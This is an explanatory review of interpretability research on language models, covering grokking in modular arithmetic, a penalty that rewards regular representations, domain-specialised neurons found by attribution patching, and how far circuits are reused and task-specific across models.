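With three parts and four layers, doubling the width of an already wide network divides the estimated share by about 64. But they describe the denominator as a coarse upper bound, so the estimate may be too small. Gradient descent also doesn't sample accurate solutions at random. Shai and colleagues' transformers learned the factored form at four times the width.

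### From pictures to language models

Kumar and colleagues treat the picture as an analogy for everything a language model can do, with each pixel corresponding to a question and its colour to the answer. The skull example shows that a model could in principle answer every question correctly and still be disorganised inside. Whether large models are actually like this is an empirical question, and most of the evidence Kumar and colleagues offer is about how models behave.

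Their clearest example is GPT-3, which added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in all three trials but gave a wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They infer that it used different procedures for different kinds of object. In 2025, GPT-4o's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Such failures are consistent with a fractured representation but don't establish one, because GPT-3 might have had a single procedure for adding and a less reliable way of picking the numbers out of a sentence about animals.

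GPT-4 counted both kinds of object correctly, but this success is just as ambiguous. Kumar and colleagues suggest that its procedures for adding may have merged, though they also point out that better coverage could have hidden the same fractures. Behaviour cannot test the hypothesis if failures support it and successes do not count against it, so researchers have to examine the computation. Kumar and colleagues cite more direct evidence from inside a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. It had learned many local rules, including one that applied only after a move on square A4 with two particular neighbours occupied, whereas a person would use one rule for capturing pieces anywhere on the board.

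The philosopher David Freeborn takes a middle position in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026). He holds that a network understands something to the extent that its internal model captures real regularities compactly and uses them to predict, so memorising examples one at a time does not count. He argues that networks often understand in this sense, but that their understanding is split into fragments, each reliable within a limited range, and uses terms that do not match the natural variables of the subject. If he is right, even a network with accurate knowledge could be hard for people to interpret.

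### Memorised and regular solutions with the same training accuracy

In one arithmetic case, a single network moves from one kind of solution to the other. Division modulo 97 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96, and counting starts again from 0 after 96. For example, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because twice 51 is 102, which is 97 + 5. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems, since dividing by zero is not allowed.

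Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a two-layer transformer on half of these problems and tested it on the rest. In one run, it reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training problems in under 1,000 steps. It got almost none of the unseen problems right for tens of thousands more steps, but then its accuracy on them rose rapidly and passed 99 per cent after about 79,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Training accuracy was nearly perfect throughout the delay, so it could not be used to tell whether the network had memorised answers or learned to divide.

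The network's internals changed more gradually. Each neuron's responses to all pairs of numbers form a 97-by-97 picture, much like the neuron pictures from Picbreeder. These pictures were highly regular by the time the network generalised, and faint, partial versions of the same patterns were visible much earlier. Sheppard and colleagues cite similar findings by Neel Nanda and others for addition. Someone inspecting the neurons could therefore have seen the new solution forming before it affected the test results.

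Capability pressure alone eventually produced the regular solution. All eight networks trained without weight decay or any other penalty generalised, but the median one took 1,255,000 steps. Weight decay cut the median to 98,000. Penalties on squared weights did little to separate functions in the small networks of the previous section, but the task here is a single operation, which a network can represent in a regular way without dividing into modules.

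### Training a network to be regular

Sheppard and colleagues' main contribution is a way to reward regularity directly. They add a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer. This network tries to compress the first network's activations into very few numbers, only two in the arithmetic experiments, and then rebuild them. The first network's loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat r_k - r_k\rVert^2$$

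Here $r_k$ might be the list of one neuron's responses to $n$ training examples, $\hat r_k$ is the organizer's reconstruction of that list, $K$ is the number of lists, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron's responses are easier to reconstruct when they follow a simple pattern than when they vary arbitrarily from example to example. The researchers rescale the responses first, so that shrinking the activations alone does not lower the penalty.

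The organizer could learn to rebuild the irregular activations, and then the method would not work. To prevent this, it learns only from the responses it already rebuilds best. In the fastest version, the share of responses it learns from falls from 50 to 10 per cent. The first network then has to change its irregular activations to fit. The fastest version applies this pressure to attention, which is how strongly the model attends to each earlier token when it produces its answer.

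| Training method | Median steps to 99% on unseen problems | Runs that got there |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Organizer alone | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| Weight decay alone | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and organizer | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and an organizer that learns from all responses | 38,000 | 8 of 8 |

The network generalised in about 12 times fewer training steps with the organizer than with weight decay alone, and in about 114 times fewer than with no penalty. Each step takes more computation, however, because there is a second network to train. The researchers also tuned the organizer by trial and error but kept weight decay at one value, so a better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap. Some versions were unreliable. For example, when the organizer compressed individual MLP neurons without weight decay, only one run in eight generalised.

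They also trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. With an organizer, more neurons had symmetrical pictures, though the results varied with the random starting weights. These networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, so some of the added regularity hurt performance. In the arithmetic task, regularity and performance on new problems improved together. An organizer acts on activations, whereas the sparsity penalties used in other small networks act on connections. It rewards patterns that it can rebuild from a few numbers, and a person may not be able to name those patterns.

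They find mixed evidence on frontier models. Studies have found orderly, low-dimensional shapes in language models' activations for counting, colours and days of the week, which they take as signs of good representations. But they also cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well after changes to a prompt that did not affect its meaning. This result is weaker evidence than the activation studies, because sensitivity to wording could have many causes. They also warn that enough special rules could hide fractures in a capable model.

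### Whether data coverage explains the disagreement

Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a model's representations may be close to unified and factored for topics with plenty of training data and fractured for topics with little. When examples are scarce, many functions fit them, and most are irregular. In support, they cite findings that grokking takes exponentially more steps as the training set shrinks, and that language models appear to memorise until their dataset passes a certain size relative to the model, then begin to generalise. Qian and colleagues' noisy networks also needed far more data to form modules when the task had more independent parts.

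This explanation fits the transformers well, because the researchers could generate as much data as they wanted and the five processes appeared in every combination. It fits the skull less well, because that network trained on all 65,536 pixels in its picture. But the network never saw a skull with a wider mouth or a different shape, so nothing in its data indicated which features should move together and which should be independent. Coverage can explain both results only if it includes such variations as well as individual inputs.

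The two lines of work also tested partly different things. Shai and colleagues showed that their transformers' representations were factored, because they kept the five processes apart, but did not measure whether they were also unified. In the experiment with independent processes, the three processes with three symbols each followed the same rules, so an ideally unified network would learn those rules once and use them three times. A network with three separate copies of the rules could have the same ten dimensions. Csordás and colleagues found this kind of duplication when their networks learned addition separately for each of two pairs of inputs. The skull's missing symmetry is also a failure to reuse one procedure in two places, so the transformers might have the skull's main fault even though the dimension count would not show it.

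More data does not always lead to separation, either. In the experiments with random tokens, the transformer learned from plenty of examples that the processes were no longer independent. With ample data, a network tends to learn the dependencies that are actually present, and these may not separate neatly into parts. Data is also not the only influence, since the organizer produced the regular solution from the same arithmetic problems in far fewer steps.

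Kumar and colleagues propose to test this directly by training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and many more, to see whether it starts to represent symmetry once for all of them. Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures and found that its neurons became less interpretable, but three arbitrary pictures have less in common than three skulls would. Even if many skulls do produce a unified representation, there will still be little data on rare subjects and new discoveries. Huang and colleagues found that larger models learn more of these rare subjects. A single model could therefore have orderly representations of common topics and fractured ones of unusual topics. Researchers who inspected only the common topics would then overestimate how easy the whole model is to understand.

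## Specialised neurons in large language models

Since nobody knows the ideal structure for ordinary text, Han and colleagues took a list of functions from neuroscience. The human brain uses largely different networks of regions for language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people's minds. The researchers tested whether language models also use different neurons for these four functions and found that they do, most clearly for language. The evidence is weaker for physical and social reasoning, and it does not show that the division becomes sharper as already capable models improve.

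### Finding the neurons behind a task

Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks made of minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. One language task asks for the verb after "The keys on the table" or "The key on the table". A physical task asks whether light is absorbed or reflected when a flashlight points at charcoal or at a steel knife blade. A social task asks how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition. The team tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept a task for a model only if it answered both prompts correctly in at least 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

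The largest model has about 2.5 million MLP neurons, so swapping in each neuron's activation from the other prompt, one neuron at a time, would take 2.5 million runs per pair. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these swaps from one run on each prompt and one calculation of slopes, like those used in training:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

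Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after "The keys on the table" and 1 after "The key on the table", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the model's preference for "are" over "is". Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that detects the plural but doesn't affect the choice of verb scores zero, as does one that affects the choice but has the same activation after both prompts.

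The formula treats the effect of a change as proportional to its size, which is only approximately true. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They scored neurons only at the last position before the answer and did not score attention heads, so the method misses contributions from attention heads and from neurons at earlier positions.

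### How separate the four domains are

Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of their top neurons on average, while tasks from different domains shared 3.0 per cent. When the researchers grouped the tasks by shared neurons alone, the four groups closely matched the four domains. The match scored 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

They then checked these estimates by ablating the top neurons for one task while the model worked on another, again using activations from the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

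| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

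Formal reasoning weighs most heavily in the averages because it accounts for two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Nine of its 20 tasks are variations on arithmetic. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be about 19 points.

Language shows a clear double dissociation from reasoning. Ablating language neurons barely affected reasoning, and ablating reasoning neurons lowered scores on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Social reasoning is much less distinct. Ablating neurons from other domains lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop from ablating social neurons. Neither comparison for this domain was statistically significant.

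The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Substituting activations from the alternative prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one 32-billion-parameter model, Han and colleagues also set the neurons to zero or to their average activation. The loss within formal reasoning fell from 33 points to between 6 and 8, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 15 to between 2 and 4. Losses within a domain were still larger than losses across domains, but the model kept most of its ability, so the neurons are specialised but do not contain the whole skill.

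### Thresholds, wording and answers

The separation is sharpest among the most important neurons. Overlap within domains is 4.3 times the overlap across them for the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 per cent. Larger sets overlap more anyway, but ablation shows a similar pattern. In the 32-billion-parameter model, ablating the top 5 per cent lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and 17 points in others. The domains still have many neurons in common. Even at the 0.1 per cent threshold, the overlap between them is 3.0 per cent, about 60 times what random sets would share.

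Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, which could produce the same grouping without any specialised reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore grouped the tasks by the wording and meaning of their prompts, using four standard measures of similarity. The best of these matched the domains with a score of 0.39, half the score for neurons. Tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. When the researchers measured similarity with a model trained to compare whole sentences, this remaining effect was about a third as large as with the cruder measures.

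These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Attribution scores depend on the answer words, so neurons that merely make numbers more likely could count as shared arithmetic neurons. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) applied the same method to a model with 410 million parameters and found that changing the answer words in artificial versions of a task replaced about 85 per cent of the task's top neurons. But Han and colleagues found that arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words used many of the same neurons, so the form of the answer is unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

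Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, chose neurons using a technique from brain imaging. They looked for social neurons by comparing activations on ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs, and for mathematical neurons by comparing activations on hard and easy sums. Across 11 language models and five models that also process images, setting the most responsive 1 per cent of neurons to zero did no more damage than zeroing random neurons. Zeroing the mathematical neurons also reduced performance on social tasks more than zeroing the social neurons did.

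This technique selects neurons that respond to a difference, whether or not they influence the answer, which is equivalent to using the first factor in the attribution formula without the second. The failure therefore does not refute Han and colleagues, although social reasoning is also the weakest domain in their study.

### The comparison with GPT-2

The most direct evidence on capability comes from GPT-2-small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions right in 77 per cent of the language pairs, not far below the large models, but in only 3, 5 and 9 per cent of the pairs for formal, physical and social reasoning. These three scores are lower than guessing would give because GPT-2 usually chose the same answer for both prompts, although the correct answer had changed.

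GPT-2's neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but hardly distinguished those kinds from one another. Neuron overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models, and GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the modular organisation appears only when a model can do the tasks. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of social and physical words, so its weak separation of the reasoning domains is also evidence that vocabulary doesn't explain the large models' modularity.

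GPT-2 lacks physical-reasoning neurons largely because it cannot do physical reasoning, so the comparison shows less about the effect of capability than it seems to. If a model does not respond differently to two prompts, it has no relevant computation to locate, and attribution patching mostly ranks noise. The comparison does not show how a model with mediocre physical reasoning would be organised. Such a model might use the same neurons for every kind of reasoning and develop separate ones as it improved, or it might have separate neurons from the start.

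GPT-2 also differs from the other models in its training data and size, and it was not tuned to follow instructions. With only one such model, we cannot tell which difference matters. GPT-2 has only about 37,000 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1 per cent is 37 neurons per task, and a few chance matches could change the overlap considerably.

Following one model through training avoids some of these problems. Li and Li trained their 410-million-parameter model from scratch and located the neurons for 14 tasks after every step. The model was learning grammar but not physical reasoning. Over the first 85 steps, the overlap between the neurons for two closely related grammar tasks rose from about 15 to 54 per cent. Apart from a brief rise in overlap, the physical tasks shared barely more neurons with one another than with tasks from other domains. This supports the claim that specialisation accompanies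 learning, though the evidence comes from two runs of one small model at the beginning of training.

Among the six large models, those that performed better did not clearly show more separation. OLMo-2-32B had the highest ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them, at 5.9, but passed the accuracy threshold on the fewest tasks, 35 of 46. Qwen2.5-72B passed on all 46 and had a ratio of 4.1. The smallest model had a ratio of 3.5 and the largest 4.3. These figures are not strictly comparable, because each model was scored only on the tasks it could do, but they provide no evidence that separation keeps increasing once a model is competent.

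### Whether grammar has its own network

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found less modularity. They compared formal tasks, which test the form of language, with functional tasks, which use language to reason or recall facts. The formal tasks included making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word. The functional tasks included naming a country's capital and tracking which object is in which box. If models had a single language network like the brain's, the formal tasks should use many of the same parts of the model and share few of them with the functional tasks.

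In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task while the rest of the model received activations from a different prompt. They measured this ability as faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

Here $m$ is the full model's performance, $m_C$ is performance with only the circuit intact, and $m_\varnothing$ is performance when everything receives the wrong activations. If $m = 10$, $m_\varnothing = -10$ and $m_C = 7$, faithfulness is 17/20, or 85 per cent, which was the minimum that Hanna and colleagues required.

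They first compared circuits by their connections. The median overlap was 15 per cent between two formal tasks and 11 per cent between a formal and a functional one. Circuits of individual neurons also overlapped little, even among formal tasks. Much of the overlap involved the MLP blocks, all of which appeared in every circuit.

A different test did separate the two groups. The researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness. Circuits for formal tasks recovered a median of 11 per cent of performance on other formal tasks, while the medians between formal and functional tasks were 1 and 5 per cent. Clustering the tasks by these results put the formal ones in a group of their own. Two circuits that share few parts can still partly perform each other's tasks if the shared parts are the most important ones. But 11 per cent is low, so this is evidence of related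 mechanisms rather than a common language module.

The choice of tasks may partly explain the disagreement with Han and colleagues. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) examined 67 grammatical patterns in seven models. Different tests of agreement between a determiner and a noun ("this hat", "these hats") shared 69 per cent of their top units on average, and different tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40 per cent. Tests in some other categories, such as rules about quantifiers, shared very few. Five of the eight language tasks in Han and colleagues' study test agreement, compared with two of Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks, so the "language" neurons that Han and colleagues found may be mostly agreement neurons.

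The studies also selected different amounts of the model. A circuit that must recover 85 per cent of performance includes many parts that contribute little, and Han and colleagues' results become less modular as the threshold widens to include more of the model. Counting shared parts could also miss functions that use the same parts but are separated by direction, a separation that Saha and colleagues report for syntax and meaning.

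### Why neurons might specialise

Han and colleagues propose that neurons specialise because mixed computations would interfere with one another, both while the model processes a sentence and while it learns. For example, an update that improves arithmetic may disrupt social reasoning if both rely on the same neurons. On this account, pressure to predict varied text well is enough to make neurons specialise.

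The pattern of overlap partly agrees with the toy models of superposition, in which features that rarely occurred together could share dimensions with little interference. Almost every text requires grammar, so language has the most opportunity to interfere with other functions, and it shares the fewest neurons with the other domains.

But the same pattern could arise from reuse, without any pressure to keep domains apart. Two addition tasks require many of the same operations, while addition and judging someone's mood share few. A network that reused whatever was useful would show more overlap within domains than across them. To favour interference over reuse as the explanation, researchers would have to show that domains share fewer neurons than expected from the operations they have in common.

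Another possible explanation is the training data. *Decodable But Not Detachable* measured what share of each neuron's activity came from different categories of text in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It divided text into English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and separately into four groups of school and university subjects. About 1 per cent of neurons had more than 60 per cent of their activity in a single language or in code. None of the 939,008 neurons reached that level for a subject group, although a simple classifier could identify the group from the model's activations more than 85 per cent of the time.

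Ablation confirmed the difference. Removing the 2 per cent of neurons most selective for Chinese from one model hardly affected its English, but cut the probability it typically gave to the correct Chinese token by a factor of about 5,000, after allowing for the effect of removing random neurons. Removing neurons selective for a subject, such as biology, had much less specific effects. The proposed reason is that Chinese and code have their own tokens, so training on them mainly changes the neurons specialised for them, while biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary, so training on either changes the same neurons.

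Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted a small model's neurons without choosing the domains in advance and likewise found groups that followed topics such as programming. A group linked to linguistics and translation lay where other groups met, which suggests it is more a shared resource than a separate module.

Differences in vocabulary could help explain why formal reasoning, with its digits and code, stands out more than physical or social reasoning in ordinary English. They explain the separation of grammar less well, because all English text has grammar. The subject study also selected neurons by how active they were, so it could have missed less active neurons that determine particular answers.

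Li and Li argue that interference cannot be the origin of the pattern, because some of the pattern exists before training. In their untrained network, two tasks on agreement between determiners and nouns, one with regular plurals and one with irregular plurals, shared 15 per cent of their top neurons, against 1 per cent expected by chance. But the two tasks have nearly identical prompts, which even a network with random weights will process similarly, so their overlap is little evidence about why grammar and reasoning use different neurons after training.

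The interference and training-data explanations predict opposite effects from changing the mixture of training text. Suppose developers trained one model on passages that each require several kinds of reasoning and another on passages that each require only one. The first model should develop more specialised neurons if specialisation arises from interference during processing, but the second should if it arises from separate clusters in the data.

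## Circuits reused across tasks

Even in models with specialised neurons, very different tasks rely on many of the same parts. This reuse could make a network easier or harder to understand. A shared part could be like a sorting routine in a computer program, which dozens of features may call but a programmer only has to understand once. It could also be like the computer's power supply, which every feature needs but which doesn't explain how any of them works. Or it could do unrelated jobs for different tasks because of superposition, so that nobody can remove one job without damaging the rest. Ablating the part harms many tasks in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

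### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

A common criticism of early research on circuits was that every task might have its own circuit, so a full list of circuits would be no simpler than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for reuse between two tasks that have little in common on the surface. In the names task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at the school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and should predict "Matthew". In the colours task, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and should give the pencil's colour.

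They traced the circuits in GPT-2 Medium by path patching, which replaces one attention head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt and lets the change reach only chosen later parts of the model. Working backwards from the answer, they found a similar sequence in both tasks. Some heads detect that a word, such as "Robert" or "pencil", has appeared before. Heads in the middle layers pass this information to mover heads, which copy whatever word they attend to into the prediction. In the names task, the middle heads are inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the repeated name so that they copy the other one. In the colours task, the middle heads are content gatherer heads, which steer the mover heads towards the right object's colour.

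Of the 32 attention heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. Each of the other seven was used in only one task. The names task used the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which makes the word it attends to less likely, and the colours task used the three content gatherers.

GPT-2 Medium always answered the colours task with one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike. If these heads are reusable, they should work for colours as they do for names once they receive the right input. To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced them and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes.

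Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers in effect marked the wrong colours for the model. Pointing the negative mover head at those colours directly lowers their probability, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. The inhibition heads are a better test because they work mainly through other heads. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of the names circuit predicts. This is good evidence of a shared subroutine whose function people can describe.

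The 78 per cent figure covers only attention heads, because the researchers did not count MLP blocks in these two circuits. Circuits for less similar tasks shared fewer components. A circuit for choosing a plausible end year for a war had 18 components and shared three with the names circuit and four with the colours circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities had 16 components, four of which were also in both the names and colours circuits.

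Reuse also seemed to fall in larger models. Of the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on each answer, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But several of the XL heads from the names task still acted as mover heads in the colours task. A larger model may have many heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can use the same method through different copies. Less overlap therefore does not show that the tasks have become easier to separate, and it gives people more parts to identify.

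### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that two tasks can use the same parts of a network without using the same method, because every task may need those parts. They propose testing whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts matter across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

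For each of 1,000 examples, they scored every part's effect on the answer and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains the parts that appear in at least half of these. They measure consistency by reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

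To measure specificity, let $\Delta_A(B)$ be the number of percentage points by which accuracy on task $A$ falls when the researchers set task $B$'s circuit to zero. With six tasks, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A(A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A(B)$$

If removing addition's own circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 points, and removing one of the other circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. A gap near zero means that performance on addition drops about equally whichever circuit the researchers remove.

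The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the names task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of a school science exam called ARC. The five models had between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani looked for circuits made of whole components and circuits made of MLP neurons. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 components and between about 229,000 and 350,000 MLP neurons.

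They also used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, both refinements of attribution patching. EAP-IG averages the slope over five points between the two prompts. RelP calculates the slope once, using modified rules meant to better match the effect of actually swapping the activations.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
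| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Extra loss compared with removing random parts, as a share of original accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |

Whole components recur from example to example, but knowing which ones are used hardly helps to tell one task from another. The tasks can be told apart by which neurons are used, though the same neurons rarely recur across examples. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced activations with their averages instead of zero.

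### Why components are not specific

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work that every task requires, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into a useful form. They did not examine what the blocks compute, so the blocks could do different work for each task.

The other three were attention heads. One sent 76 per cent of its attention to the marker that opens the text, a common pattern in heads that are contributing little. Another sent 74 per cent to the body of the prompt, including 34 per cent to the digits in the addition task and 47 per cent to the names in the names task. It seems to find the relevant words whatever the task, so it may perform a specific, reusable operation rather than provide general support. The third divided its attention between the opening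 marker and the prompt, and favoured the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

The circuits' size may explain much of their lack of specificity. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the circuits found with EAP-IG contained an average of 20 to 24 of them per example, depending on the task, and very few attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for addition included all 28 blocks. Removing nearly every MLP block would cripple a model at any task, so the gap could hardly be large. The size of the blocks could also make the circuits look consistent. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has about 9,000 neurons, and if such large parts nearly always outscore single heads, the same blocks will fill the circuit for every example.

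The RelP results fit this explanation. In the two Gemma models, RelP's circuits contained about a third of the MLP blocks on average, and the specificity gaps were 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, the circuits contained about two thirds or more of the blocks, and the gaps were between −1.0 and 1.1. Five models are too few to establish the connection. Ablating RelP's component circuits also did little more damage than ablating random ones, which makes the gaps harder to interpret.

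Addition shows that components can be specific to one task. For each of six tasks, Li and Subramani took the components that appeared in every example's circuit and separated those shared with another task from those exclusive to that task. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

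### Why neurons rarely recur

The recurring neurons make up only about 4 per cent of each example's circuit, but removing them lowers accuracy more than removing random neurons does, and the difference is roughly half of the model's original accuracy. Much of the model's accuracy therefore seems to depend on this small recurring core. The names task was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy.

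Many of the other neurons may represent the content of an example rather than the method for solving it. Li and Subramani found evidence for this when they repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the names examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, while removing each example's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the wording of the template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A model's neuron circuit could therefore vary between examples even if the model always uses the same method, because different names activate different features.

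Autoencoder features were not both consistent and specific either. Their average reuse was 17 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for neurons in the same model, and their specificity was about the same. Their circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features instead of 2,242 neurons, so a person would have fewer parts to explain.

### Disagreement between scoring methods

EAP-IG and RelP, two methods for scoring a network's components, often disagreed about which components mattered. Their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. The component circuits they found for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while those EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A circuit diagram may therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task.

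This makes any particular list of shared components unreliable. The contrast between components and neurons is more reliable because it appeared under both methods. The account of the names and colours circuits is also more reliable than a count of shared parts, because Merullo and colleagues examined what the heads did and tested a prediction about them.

### Consistency during training

Li and Subramani also followed the components of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, through roughly 4 trillion tokens of training. Here they counted a component as part of a task's circuit only if it appeared in at least 95 per cent of examples. Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 per cent depending on the task. Most of the drop occurred between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was 19 to 26 per cent for the names task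 and below 20 per cent for the others.

For addition, the science exam and the multiple-choice colour task, this is weak evidence that circuits become less consistent as a model becomes more capable, because the model performed near chance on them for most of that stage. A barely trained model may process all prompts of one format alike, so its circuits could be consistent even if it can't do the task. The names task provides better evidence, because consistency fell while the model had a working circuit. A larger version of that circuit, made from the top 30 per cent of components, was already causally important after 9 billion tokens.

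The pattern became mixed in the final stage of training, which used selected, higher-quality data. Accuracy on the multiple-choice colour task rose from 38 to 98 per cent, and reuse rose to between 30 and 33 per cent. Reuse on the names task fell to 7 per cent. Consistency can therefore increase or decrease as a model becomes competent. The researchers did not measure specificity during training, so these results do not show whether tasks became easier to separate.

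### Comparison with domain-specific neurons

Han and colleagues found that neurons specialise by domain, while Li and Subramani found that components do not specialise by task. These findings can both be true because Han and colleagues found the important neurons for all four domains concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with language neurons also common in early ones. A single MLP block can therefore contain one set of neurons for arithmetic and another for social reasoning, and removing the whole block destroys both.

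| | Han and colleagues | Li and Subramani | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | MLP neurons | Components and MLP neurons | Connections, components and the separate numbers in each component's output |
| Selection | Top 0.1% by effect summed over a task | Top 10% on each example, then those in at least half of examples | Enough top-scoring parts to recover 85% of performance |
| Model size | 24 to 123 billion parameters | 2.6 to 4 billion | 2 to 8 billion |
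| Tasks | 46, in four domains | Six | Ten, formal or functional |

The studies mostly agree about MLP neurons. The neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found in Gemma 2 2B were still specific, though they contained about 0.9 per cent of its neurons, roughly nine times the share that Han and colleagues selected. The circuits also became less specific as they included less important neurons. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30 per cent for each example instead of the top 10 per cent, the gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

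The choice of tasks affects what counts as modular. Han and colleagues treat overlap between two arithmetic tasks as evidence for a module, but any overlap tends to lower the specificity gap. The neuron circuits for the easy and hard science questions overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, which suggests a shared science or exam module by Han and colleagues' definition, but a lack of specificity by the specificity gap. Li and Subramani could not test the division into four domains because they used only six tasks, none of them on grammar or social reasoning.

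The results also depend on how researchers test a circuit. Removing a circuit also removes any parts of it that all tasks use, which hurts performance on every task. When Hanna and colleagues instead ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, formal tasks grouped separately from functional ones, even when the circuits consisted of whole components. Removing different sets of components can therefore harm the same tasks, even if the sets differ in which tasks they can perform.

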